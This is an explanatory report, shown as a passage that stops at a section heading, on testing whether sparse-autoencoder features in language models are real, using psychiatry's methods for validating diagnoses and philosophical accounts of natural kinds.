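# Testing whether interpretability features are real, using psychiatry's methods for validating diagnoses

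## Sparse-dictionary features and psychiatric diagnoses: the background

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does between its input and its output. One of its main tools since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers give each direction a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "security flaw in code", and many then call it a feature of the model. Researchers still disagree about whether it is one. An SAE will produce some set of directions for almost any data, so the directions may reflect the method more than the model.

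Psychiatry has a similar problem with its diagnoses. No blood test or scan confirms schizophrenia or major depression. Psychiatrists diagnose each from a pattern of symptoms, and somebody had to decide which symptoms to include. In 1970 two psychiatrists in St. Louis proposed a list of studies for judging whether such a pattern corresponds to a distinct illness. Their successors extended the list, argued over it, and found that many familiar diagnoses did poorly in such studies.

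### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At any layer, the model's state for a token is a list of numbers called activations. Just as a list of two numbers is a point in a plane, a list of several thousand is a point in a space with that many dimensions. In the transformer, the design behind current chat assistants, the most studied list is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

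Each number in the list is called a neuron, and a single neuron often stands for more than one thing. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The linear representation hypothesis shifts the search from neurons to directions. Suppose the model registers that a text is in French by moving the activations along one fixed direction, and moves them further the more strongly the property is present. If it treats other properties the same way, the activations are a weighted sum. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write this as

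$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j} \rho_j(x)\, w_j ,$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction for property $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ is how much of that property the input has. On a strong version of the hypothesis every concept works like this; on a weak version only some do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces.

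A plane can hold only two mutually perpendicular directions, and a space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$. A model that represents more than $d$ properties must let some directions overlap, so reading off one property also picks up traces of others, which is called interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data. They found that when the properties were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, the networks represented more properties than they had dimensions, despite the interference. The paper calls this superposition.

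Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension. The network stores their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$, so 1 means the first feature is present, −1 means the second is, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each feature occurs independently with probability $p$, a readout that handles positive and negative values separately recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 99 percent when $p = 0.01$. A purely linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

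Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, if two features lie on perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular. Barez and colleagues therefore still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

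### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to work backwards from the sums to the list. This is dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and engineers had studied for decades on images and other signals. An SAE is a version cheap enough to run on billions of activations. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list $z$ of non-negative numbers:

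$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (h - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

The matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$ come out of training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, a learned unit of the SAE. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by giving every latent a direction $d_i$ of length one and adding these up in proportion to $z$:

$$\hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

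The full set of directions is the dictionary. It usually holds many more directions than the space has dimensions. Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small, on average, over a large sample of activations:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty proportional to total latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The researcher picks $\lambda$ to set the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and stretching the directions to match.

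The sparsity penalty also pushes the values of active latents somewhat below their true strength. Later designs avoid this in various ways. A Top-k SAE, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token.

Two papers from the AI company Anthropic made the method prominent, and both are now mainly of historical interest. Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a token. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, though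 they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models was evidence for the first view.

### One point, two dictionaries

A two-dimensional example shows why the question does not answer itself. Take the point (−1, 1.73), and set all the offsets to zero.

The first dictionary contains three directions spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). The encoder uses the same directions and takes the dot product of the point with each, which gives −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving one active latent with a value of 2. Multiplying that latent's direction, (−0.5, 0.866), by 2 gives the original point.

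The second dictionary contains the four compass directions, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The same procedure gives −1, 1, 1.73 and −1.73. Only the two latents with positive values are active, one with strength 1 along (−1, 0) and one with strength 1.73 along (0, 1), and their sum is again exactly the original point.

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, but they differ in the total activity that the sparsity term penalizes, which is 2 units for the first and 2.73 for the second. This ranking depends on the point being reconstructed. The first dictionary needs two latents of strength 1 to build (−1, 0), while the second needs only one. Over a whole dataset, the dictionary with the lower penalty is the one whose directions lie where the data are densest, and those are not guaranteed to be the directions the network uses.

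Suppose the network does use two separate features, along (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and that in the training data they always occur together in the proportion 1 to 1.73. Every activation then falls on a single line. The sparsest description has one latent along (−0.5, 0.866), so the SAE finds one feature where the network has two. More data of the same kind would not help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, states that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always co-occur without further assumptions. An input on which only one feature occurs might separate them, as might an intervention that changes only one.

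Even within one dictionary, the strengths need not be unique. The three directions in the first dictionary add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 produce the same point as 0, 2 and 0. Only the preference for few active latents selects the second set. A dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates the classical result on when that preference is enough: if the spark exceeds $2m$, no point has two different descriptions using $m$ or fewer directions. The three-direction dictionary has a spark of 3, so descriptions with one latent are unique, but the result does not guarantee this for descriptions with two.

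A related result shows that a Top-k SAE that reconstructs its data perfectly, at exactly the intended sparsity, has learned features that are unique up to reordering and rescaling. Real SAEs fall short of perfect reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues report only that theirs explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Uniqueness results of this type also require that the dictionary's directions not crowd together, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as poorly understood whether SAEs learn such dictionaries. Barez and colleagues think crowding is probably unavoidable in large language models, whose features are correlated. The theory therefore does not generally justify treating a trained dictionary as the true one, and in practice two runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce different dictionaries.

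### Latents and features

The example depends on distinguishing two things that much of the literature calls by the same name. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) reserves "feature" for a concept the model actually operates on and "latent" for a learned SAE direction that may encode it. The last case above had two features and one latent.

Other papers use the word "feature" in different ways. Templeton and colleagues call the SAE's units features, as does *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), which uses "concept" for the property in the input. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

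"The SAE has 34 million features" is true by construction if "feature" means a unit of the SAE, because the researchers set that number before training. If "feature" means a property of the model, the sentence is a strong empirical claim and probably false, because about 65 percent of the SAE's units never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. From here on, "latent" means the SAE's unit and "feature" means the property of the model that the latent is supposed to capture. Validating a feature means gathering evidence that a given latent captures one.

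### How psychiatry came to validate its diagnoses

In the 1950s psychoanalysis dominated American psychiatry, and psychoanalysts generally thought little of diagnosis, which some believed could harm patients. Studies from 1949 onwards found that two psychiatrists diagnosing the same patients agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. According to *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* (Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy, 2010), participants at a three-day conference in 1953 on evaluating psychiatric treatments admitted at the end that nobody could judge whether a treatment worked, because there were no standard criteria for diagnosis or outcome.

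The psychiatry department at Washington University in St. Louis was almost alone in resisting the trend. Eli Robins, Samuel Guze and George Winokur built its teaching and research around diagnosis and the natural course of illness. In Robins's mid-1950s study of suicides, for example, interviewers asked relatives and doctors a fixed set of questions, and two researchers then diagnosed each case independently. Cases with too little evidence were classified as "undiagnosed", a category Robins introduced for them.

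Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, turned this attitude into a method with five phases:

1. clinical description
2. laboratory study
3. delimitation from other disorders
4. follow-up study
5. family study

They tried it on schizophrenia and concluded that patients with a good prognosis and patients with a poor one have different illnesses. The phases do not run strictly in order. Rodríguez Puente (2026), in *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, stresses the feedback between them. After a disappointing family study, the researcher revises the clinical description, and repeating this cycle should produce groups of patients who are increasingly alike in symptoms, outcome and cause.

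Two years later the same department published explicit criteria for 14 disorders, known as the Feighner criteria after the first author, John Feighner. Each diagnosis had a checklist and a threshold. Definite depression, for example, required five of eight symptoms. The list derived from a 1957 paper that required six of ten. When a historian of the criteria later asked that paper's author how he had chosen six, he answered, "It sounded about right." As far as Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy could establish, nobody had specifically tested the new cutoff either. Some SAE settings are similarly uncertain. Templeton and colleagues set their sparsity coefficient to 5 but wrote that another value might well have worked better.

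Robert Spitzer worked with Robins on an expanded set of criteria during the 1970s, then persuaded the task force for the third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III) to use checklists throughout. The American Psychiatric Association published the manual in 1980. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (2025), the manual deliberately left out theories of cause and aimed first at agreement between clinicians. Its authors also cared about validity, but they had too little evidence to establish it and hoped validity would follow once everyone was diagnosing the same way.

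DSM categories mostly failed to meet Robins and Guze's standards. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (2012), an exchange of views among specialists, calls this failure the "great shock" of the preceding forty years. An earlier review, *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* (2009), goes through Robins and Guze's phases one at a time and reports that laboratory abnormalities were not specific to any one disorder, patients typically had several diagnoses, diagnoses changed over time, and a single family could contain a wide variety of disorders.

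### Reliability, validity and utility

Three terms from this history recur throughout the report. The first, *reliability*, is agreement between repeated applications of the same procedure to the same cases. High reliability is easy to achieve if the categories don't have to mean anything. Psychiatrists who sorted patients by the first letter of their surnames would agree almost perfectly but learn nothing about illness.

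Rodríguez Puente notes that *validity* has no widely accepted definition. In the most demanding sense, a diagnosis is valid if it corresponds to a real disease. The working sense, *diagnostic validity*, is the extent to which evidence such as course of illness or family history supports the diagnosis as a distinct condition. These lines of evidence are called *validators*, a term from Kenneth Kendler, who in 1980 reworked the five phases into a longer list. The list DSM committees now use descends from his.

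Psychology has a related idea, *construct validity*, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced for mental tests. It is the extent to which evidence supports the claim that a measure tracks the quantity it is named after. For a latent labelled "deception", one can ask both whether it tracks anything distinct in the model and whether what it tracks is deception.

*Utility* is how much a category helps with prediction or action, whether or not it marks a natural division. "Weed" is useful to gardeners, although it isn't a botanical group. The merged latent in the two-dimensional example could be both reliable and useful, even though it represents two of the network's features as one. It might appear in every training run and work well as an alarm, as long as the two features kept occurring together.

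### The five phases and their counterparts on features

Robins and Guze's phases work best when the evidence is independent of the definition. If a checklist mentions only symptoms, illness among patients' relatives can be evidence for or against it. The Feighner criteria for schizophrenia already required six months of illness, so chronic illness at follow-up is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it seems.

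SAE features can be checked in a similar way. Bricken and colleagues point out that training uses only the activations and ignores what a direction does to the model's output, so effects on the output can serve as a check. The table below extends this reasoning to all five phases. The pairing is this report's own, based on the psychiatric and technical literatures, and no published protocol appears to make it.

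| Phase | Question about a diagnosis | Test on a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical description | Which symptoms occur together, and in whom? | Establish which inputs activate the latent, and whether its label predicts its activity on new inputs |
| Laboratory study | Do measurements other than the symptoms set these patients apart? | Remove the feature's contribution (ablation) or add to it (steering), and see whether the output changes as the label predicts |
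| Delimitation from other disorders | Do the criteria keep out patients who have something else? | Compare the latent with its nearest neighbours, including narrower latents that may have taken over part of its work |
| Follow-up study | Do patients keep the diagnosis and share an outcome? | Track the feature through further training and into contexts unlike those where it was found |
| Family study | Is the disorder more common among relatives? | Look for the feature in related models, such as fine-tuned versions of the same one |

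Psychiatry's validation criteria fit interpretability most closely on clinical description and delimitation, where the two fields do much the same thing. They fit least well on laboratory study, because Robins and Guze meant measurements of the patient, while ablation and steering change the model. These interventions are more like response to treatment, which Kendler's revision added to the list later. Researchers can also intervene on a model far more freely than psychiatrists can on a patient, repeating an experiment thousands of times with everything else held fixed.

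Family studies can also be done on models, but they have the same best-known weakness as in psychiatry, which is that relatives share a household as well as genes. Related models share training data as well as structure, so a feature that appears in two of them may reflect the text they learned from more than how either one computes.

The table has no row for two tests that interpretability needs. The first is to retrain the SAE and check whether the same latents reappear. This tests reliability, which Robins and Guze did not make a separate phase. The second is to run the method on a network that has learned nothing and count how many convincing features it finds.

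## Deciding what it would mean for a feature to be real

Each test in that table, like the two it leaves out, can be evidence about more than one claim about a model. A researcher who calls a latent labelled "Arabic text" a real feature may mean that it is one of the basic units the model computes with. A weaker claim is that some mechanism makes several facts about the model occur together, such as which inputs activate the latent and which words it makes more likely. The weakest claim is that the latent is a useful category for people who study or monitor the model.

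Evidence can refute one of these claims without refuting the others. If a larger SAE replaces the "Arabic text" latent with five latents for different dialects, that counts against the claim that the original latent is a basic unit. The model could still have a mechanism for Arabic that all five dialects share, and an Arabic detector built on the original latent would work as well as before.

Philosophers of psychiatry sort views about diagnoses in a similar way. Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2010) compare four answers to the question in their title, *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* One is that a disorder is whatever a culture defines it to be. They object that this leaves out the shared physiology by which doctors could identify the same disorder in different cultures. The other three answers, essentialism, practical kinds and mechanistic property clusters, correspond fairly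 closely to the three claims about features.

### Features as basic units

An essentialist holds that all members of a kind share some property that makes them what they are and causes their other characteristics. For example, an atom is hydrogen if and only if it has one proton. Kendler and colleagues think this works for chemical elements and for diseases caused by a single gene, but not for psychiatric disorders, which have many causes and blurred boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychiatry* describes a less demanding position, the strong interpretation of the medical model. On this view, genuine mental illnesses are destructive processes in biological systems, not just sets of symptoms that occur together, but the process behind an illness need not be identical in every patient.

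The strong feature hypothesis is the nearest thing to essentialism about features. Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described it in 2024 to criticize it. It assumes that the model represents everything it computes with as directions (the strong linear representation hypothesis), and that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without looking at the rest of the model. If both assumptions are true, a long enough list of features describes the model completely. Smith doubted that many researchers would defend this view once someone spelled it out, but he thought much SAE research relied on it, especially proposals to establish that a model is safe by listing its features and checking each one.

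His objections affect what a validator would have to show, because a clear label is neither necessary nor sufficient for a basic unit. Imagine a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with spare capacity can learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Each latent has a clear label and activates on exactly the right images, but none is a unit the model uses. A basic unit can also lack a clear label. A model might keep a running count while it carries out an internal procedure, as a computer program does in a loop. That count would be a basic unit of the computation, but it would match nothing in the input or the output, so a researcher who looked only at those would find no label for it.

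Another objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess program that searches many moves ahead may rank one move above another as a result of the whole search, without storing a reason for the ranking anywhere. If a language model's tendency to deceive worked like this, there would be no "deception" latent to validate, and even a complete list of features would leave out the tendency. Some tacit processing seems unavoidable in any case. If the model uses an Arabic feature to recognize Arabic, we still have to explain why that feature activates on Arabic, and we cannot keep appealing to further features forever.

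These arguments are about what a network could contain, so they don't establish what any particular network does contain. The hypothesis does, however, predict that SAEs above some size should settle on one set of features. In 2024 Smith knew of no sign of this, even in small artificial networks. He later thought that the field had largely moved away from the strong feature hypothesis, and that he should have called it wrong rather than just doubtful.

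### Features as useful categories

Someone who thinks of diagnoses as practical kinds looks for useful categories and sets aside whether they are real. Peter Zachar, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, had defended this approach in earlier work. He and his two co-authors see it as implicit in the DSM, whose diagnoses do not have to rest on shared causes.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes a pragmatic view of features. It criticizes the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", a single natural division of a network into parts. Researchers who make this assumption see feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, as a sign that they have not yet found the right dictionary. Williams and colleagues think there may be no right one. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a simple event when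 they study a circuit of neurons, and as the result of ion channels opening and closing when they study the cell. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports "causal understanding, prediction, and intervention". This is stricter than usefulness alone, because a latent that happened to correlate with fraud in last month's data might help with prediction but would add nothing to causal understanding. Their position is compatible with the claim that features are clusters with underlying mechanisms, as long as that claim doesn't require a single correct set of clusters.

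A claim only that a category is useful is the easiest to validate, because it just requires measuring how well the category works for its intended purpose. It is also the least help in predicting how well the category will work under new conditions. For example, if researchers don't know why the "Arabic text" latent detects Arabic, they can't say much about when it will stop doing so.

### Boyd's property clusters

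The philosopher Richard Boyd developed the theory of homeostatic property clusters (HPCs) from the late 1980s onwards as a middle way between essences and conventions. According to Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, he was answering a challenge that he attributed to another philosopher, Ian Hacking. If a category has no sharp edges, the challenge went, then people decide what belongs in it, and nature does not. Tsou, in *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification, and the history of the DSM*, summarizes Boyd's answer in three steps:

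1. Some properties tend to occur together in nature.
2. There is a cause for this. Either the presence of some of the properties favours the presence of others, or underlying mechanisms maintain them, or both.
3. A kind term, such as "giraffe", applies to the things in which most of the properties cluster for that reason.

A giraffe needs an exceptionally powerful heart because of its long neck, and its grasping tongue helps it eat from trees. No single property is essential to a kind, so a crocodile that has lost its teeth is still a crocodile. Generalizations about a kind are reliable because the same causes are at work in its members. Biologists can therefore examine a few giraffes and expect most of what they learn to hold for the next one.

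Kendler and colleagues adapted the theory to psychiatric disorders under the name mechanistic property clusters. In their version, the mechanisms operate at several levels and reinforce one another. Disorders, like species, have typical and marginal cases, but Kendler and colleagues still regard disorders as "objectively grounded features of the causal structure of the mind/brain".

Tsou applies the idea to schizophrenia. Antipsychotic drugs reduce dopamine activity in one brain pathway and relieve delusions and hallucinations. Large doses of stimulants raise dopamine activity in the same pathway and can cause delusions and hallucinations, which antipsychotics treat. Evidence from both raising and lowering dopamine activity is stronger than evidence from only one, although Tsou admits that the account is oversimplified. The account also covers only some of the symptoms of schizophrenia, so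 it does not explain why all of them tend to occur together.

Tsou also answers Hacking's objection that people learn their diagnosis and may change their behaviour to fit it, so the category keeps changing. Tsou replies that this forces a revision of the diagnosis only if many patients change in the same way. The objection applies less to language models, because a model does not normally learn what label researchers have given to one of its latents. Something similar could happen if developers used the latent's activity as a training signal, because the model would then change in response to the measurement.

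Two 2026 papers extend the theory in different directions. De Canson (2026) argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that if diseases are natural kinds at all, an underlying mechanism defines each one. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage myelin, the sheath around nerve fibres, and leave plaques that impair signalling. A plaque on the optic nerve causes loss of vision, and the plaques appear as lesions on scans. Drugs that suppress the immune system help many patients because immune cells drive the damage, and disability increases over time because more myelin is lost. One mechanism therefore explains the symptoms, test results, response to treatment and prognosis. De Canson accepts that psychiatry's current categories may fail this standard. Depression and anxiety overlap so much that the real diseases may not correspond to either.

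Fried's review *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, published in March 2026, gives no single mechanism this role. He starts with properties that make one another more likely, as when poor sleep leads to poor concentration, and adds shared causes such as trauma and poverty. The resulting clusters are real but messy, and in his view researchers have to superimpose diagnoses on them. To illustrate the method, he mapped 29 measures from 1,193 students, including symptoms, finances, personality and childhood adversity, and plotted each student as a point in the resulting space. The map shows where students with severe depression are concentrated, but Fried draws no empirical conclusions from it.

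The disagreement comes from Boyd's second step, which allows both kinds of cause. De Canson deliberately uses the narrower version, in which there is always an underlying mechanism. On her account, discovering the mechanism can show that a category was wrong. Fried holds that several classifications can be scientifically sound, and that the choice between them depends on whether the user wants to treat patients, allocate services or study causes.

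Fried argues that his view would explain why diagnoses vary so much internally and overlap so heavily. This is weak evidence, because badly chosen categories would have the same faults even if neater ones existed. His warning about circular explanation is more useful here. A person does not sleep badly because of generalized anxiety disorder if that diagnosis is only a summary of problems that include bad sleep. Likewise, "the model answered in Arabic because its Arabic feature was active" explains nothing if "Arabic feature" just means whatever is active when the model answers in Arabic.

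### An "Arabic text" feature as a cluster

The table lists what specifically a researcher would look for under the HPC theory, using a hypothetical "Arabic text" latent in the middle layers of a language model. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) applies the theory to general intelligence in AI systems, but its application to a single feature is this report's own.

| Property | What one would expect | What would produce it |
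|---|---|---|
| Inputs that trigger it | Arabic text on many subjects, and little else | Earlier weights that write the direction when Arabic characters or words are present |
| Tokens it promotes | Pieces of Arabic words | Overlap between the direction and the output weights for those tokens |
| Effects of removal | Worse predictions on Arabic text, with little change elsewhere | Loss of that overlap, and loss of input to later components |
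| Later components that read it | Neurons or attention heads (parts that move information between tokens) involved in Arabic grammar or translation | Overlap between the direction and those components' input weights |

Most of the right-hand column comes down to a few dot products. Let $d$ be the latent's direction and $z$ its activation on the current token, so that it contributes $z\,d$ to the residual stream. Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has a vector of output weights $v_t$, and each later neuron has a vector of input weights $u$. If we ignore the rescaling that most models apply along the way, the contribution changes the token's score and the neuron's input directly by

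$$z\,(v_t \cdot d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad z\,(u \cdot d).$$

With $z = 4$ and $v_t \cdot d = 0.5$, the token's score rises by 2. This multiplies its odds by about 7.4 relative to a token whose output weights have no overlap with the direction. Removing the contribution lowers the score by the same 2. The promoted tokens and the direct effect of removal are therefore one finding, and counting them as two overstates the evidence. Removal can also have indirect effects through later components that read the direction, and these do add information.

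Agreement between a feature's inputs and outputs is more informative, because they depend on different weights. Any direction will raise the scores of some tokens, but if the direction that Arabic text activates also raises the scores of Arabic tokens, that match needs an explanation. In the earliest layers the explanation can be uninteresting, because some models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. In those models, a direction close to a token's input vector will promote that token automatically.

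An HPC allows exceptions, so the latent could qualify even if it missed some short Arabic words or responded weakly to Persian, which uses a similar script. The four properties must still tend to occur together, and the weights must explain why.

A latent could also have the first property and none of the others. Slightly low iron often produces no symptoms, only an abnormal blood test, so de Canson doesn't count it as a disease. It belongs to a disease only when it reduces haemoglobin enough to deprive the tissues of oxygen. Similarly, a latent could track Arabic perfectly but have no effect on anything later in the model. That correlation is a fact about the activations, and a researcher could use it to detect Arabic, but on the HPC view the latent is not yet a feature.

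Training might also hold the cluster together. If an update weakened the direction, the model would predict Arabic text less well, and later updates would tend to repair the damage. This is the closest thing in a network to homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature steady. But training protects the direction only indirectly, by protecting the model's performance. If the weights that write the direction and the weights that read it shift together, the model can handle Arabic just as well using a new direction, which the old latent will no longer match.

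Once training stops, the weights no longer change and this pressure is gone. De Canson distinguishes the historical cause of a disease from its underlying cause. Smoking may have started a lung cancer, but the uncontrolled division of lung cells produces the symptoms. In a finished model, training is the historical cause of a feature and the weights are the underlying cause. An argument that training would have rewarded an Arabic feature is therefore a reason to look for one, but it does not show that a particular latent has captured it.

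### Clusters that belong to the text

The first row of the table is the easiest to check and the most misleading. Arabic characters, words and names occur together because people write in Arabic. A network that turns similar inputs into similar activations will preserve some of this grouping, whether or not the network uses it. An SAE trained on the activations can then learn a latent that responds to Arabic text and very little else. The cluster is real, but it comes from how people write, and it can exist even if nothing in the model treats Arabic as a unit.

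The other three rows help with this case, since a grouping that the model doesn't use should have no particular effect on the output, and no later components should read it in particular. They help much less when one latent has merged two of the model's features because the text nearly always pairs them, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. Suppose the two features are for Arabic and political news. The merged latent will respond to Arabic political news and promote Arabic political vocabulary. Removing it will harm predictions on such text, and later components will read it, some for the language and some for the topic. It passes every row of the table, even though it combines two separate mechanisms that appear together only because of the choice of text.

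Reynolds describes a similar mistake in tests of whole systems. A model may recall facts well when it can search documents, then invent answers when the search is off. The original score, he writes, "was measuring the database, not the model". He proposes retesting abilities after a delay, without outside tools or with different kinds of problems, to see whether they still occur together. The equivalent test for a feature uses inputs that break the text's usual correlations, such as an Arabic recipe or an English report on an election, to check whether the latent's activity, its readers and its effects still occur together.

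Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, the thing it represents. If the inputs that trigger a feature have a coherent theme, that suggests a content, such as Arabic political news, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this alone that the model has a single vehicle for it.

### Who decides where a mechanism ends

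If a mechanism defines a feature, researchers need a way to tell whether they have found one mechanism or two. Carl Craver raised this difficulty in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), a year before his psychiatric paper with Kendler and Zachar. He argued that conventions are "partly but ineliminably" involved in deciding which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where a mechanism begins and ends. If he is right, Boyd's theory cannot settle disputes about classification on the facts alone.

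Onishi and Serpico divide the objection into three problems, each of which has a version for features. The boundary problem is how to decide which parts belong to a mechanism. The mechanism behind "Arabic text" could start at the weights that write the direction or at the input vectors for individual Arabic characters, and it could end at the first component that reads the direction or at the final choice of word. Including only parts that make a difference does not solve the problem, because almost every part makes some difference and somebody has to decide how much is enough.

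The problem of abstraction is how finely to describe the mechanism. A model may process Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic mostly the same way but with some differences, so a coarse description gives one mechanism and a fine one gives two. Using the finest possible description doesn't solve the problem. Onishi and Serpico report the philosopher Benjamin Jantzen's point that generalization becomes trivial if members of a kind have to match in every detail. Similarly, a large enough SAE dictionary could give every data point its own latent, and a latent that applies to only one data point can't be used to predict anything about the others.

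The remaining problem is that causes and clusters do not correspond one to one. People contract HIV in several ways but develop the same disease mechanism, whereas late syphilis can take different forms in different patients. In a model, one set of weights might write the Arabic direction in response to Arabic script and another in response to a request for an Arabic translation. The same direction might affect vocabulary in one context and punctuation in another. A researcher who classifies by cause will therefore count features differently from one who classifies by effect.

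Onishi and Serpico's discussion of Muhammad Ali Khalidi suggests that the objection applies to neural networks too, even though researchers can read every weight and draw the complete causal graph. Khalidi replaces mechanisms with causal networks and identifies natural kinds with the highly connected points in them. Suppose property A produces an effect when either B or C is present. One can draw "A with B or C" as a single point, "A with B" and "A with C" as two points, or A alone with B and C as background conditions. These drawings describe the same facts but contain different numbers of points, and therefore suggest different numbers of kinds. Similarly, someone who knows every weight in a neural network still has to decide which weights to group.

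Matthew Slater responds by dropping the mechanism and requiring only that the cluster be stable. In much practical work on features, researchers already check that a latent's properties hold together and leave the cause for later. Onishi and Serpico argue that stability alone cannot support some of the inferences scientists make about kinds. For example, a researcher who knows which weights sustain a feature is better placed to predict whether it will survive another round of training than one who knows only that it has been stable so far.

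de Canson keeps the mechanism and accepts part of the objection. On boundaries, she refers to existing theories about which parts belong to a mechanism, without choosing among them. One of these, Craver's own, is mutual manipulability: a part belongs if changing it changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. This is hard to test in a brain, but in a model it takes two experiments. The researcher disables a component to see whether the model's handling of Arabic suffers, then switches the input to Arabic to see whether the component's activity changes. The threshold for a large enough change is still a choice.

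De Canson's reply about abstraction is stronger. Some patients with multiple sclerosis partially recover after relapses because their bodies repair some of the myelin, while others lack this repair and decline steadily. Doctors treat these as one disease or two depending on what they need to decide, which she accepts. But multiple sclerosis and heart disease are not a single disease under any description, because no mechanism underlies those two and nothing else. A researcher may similarly choose "Arabic" or "Egyptian Arabic" as the feature. But if a latent responds to Arabic and to academic citations through unrelated sets of weights, it is not one feature, whatever the researcher's interests.

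Onishi and Serpico conclude that any satisfactory account of natural kinds will include human interests, though they do not think this makes all categories equally natural. Someone validating a feature therefore has to choose the level of description before testing it. Finding five dialect latents in a larger SAE does not refute the claim that the model has a mechanism for Arabic in general. That claim would be doubtful if the five latents had no downstream components in common that use them, or if removing what the latents share made no difference to the model's Arabic.

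## Describing the feature and testing its label

After choosing a level of description, researchers still have to write the description. An SAE gives each latent a direction and an activation on each token, but no name, so researchers have to work out from examples what the latent responds to. Clinicians do much the same when they see several patients with similar complaints and try to write down what the patients have in common.

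### From examples to a label

Researchers usually start by running the model over a large body of text and recording how strongly the latent fires on each token. They then collect its maximally activating examples, the passages where it fires most strongly, and look for a common theme. For example, Templeton and colleagues illustrated their "Golden Gate Bridge" latent with passages from the 20 texts that activated it most.

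Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the work for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. GPT-4 read a neuron's top examples and wrote a short explanation. A language model then used only the explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The explanation's simulation score is the correlation between the guessed and true activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the procedure to SAEs, usually scoring each explanation on five passages where the latent fired strongly and five random ones.

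Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced yes-or-no tests that take less compute. In detection scoring, a language model reads the explanation and a passage, then judges whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the model reads the explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marks are in the right places. People rated how well 81 explanations fitted sample passages, and their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

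### Why the top examples cannot confirm the label

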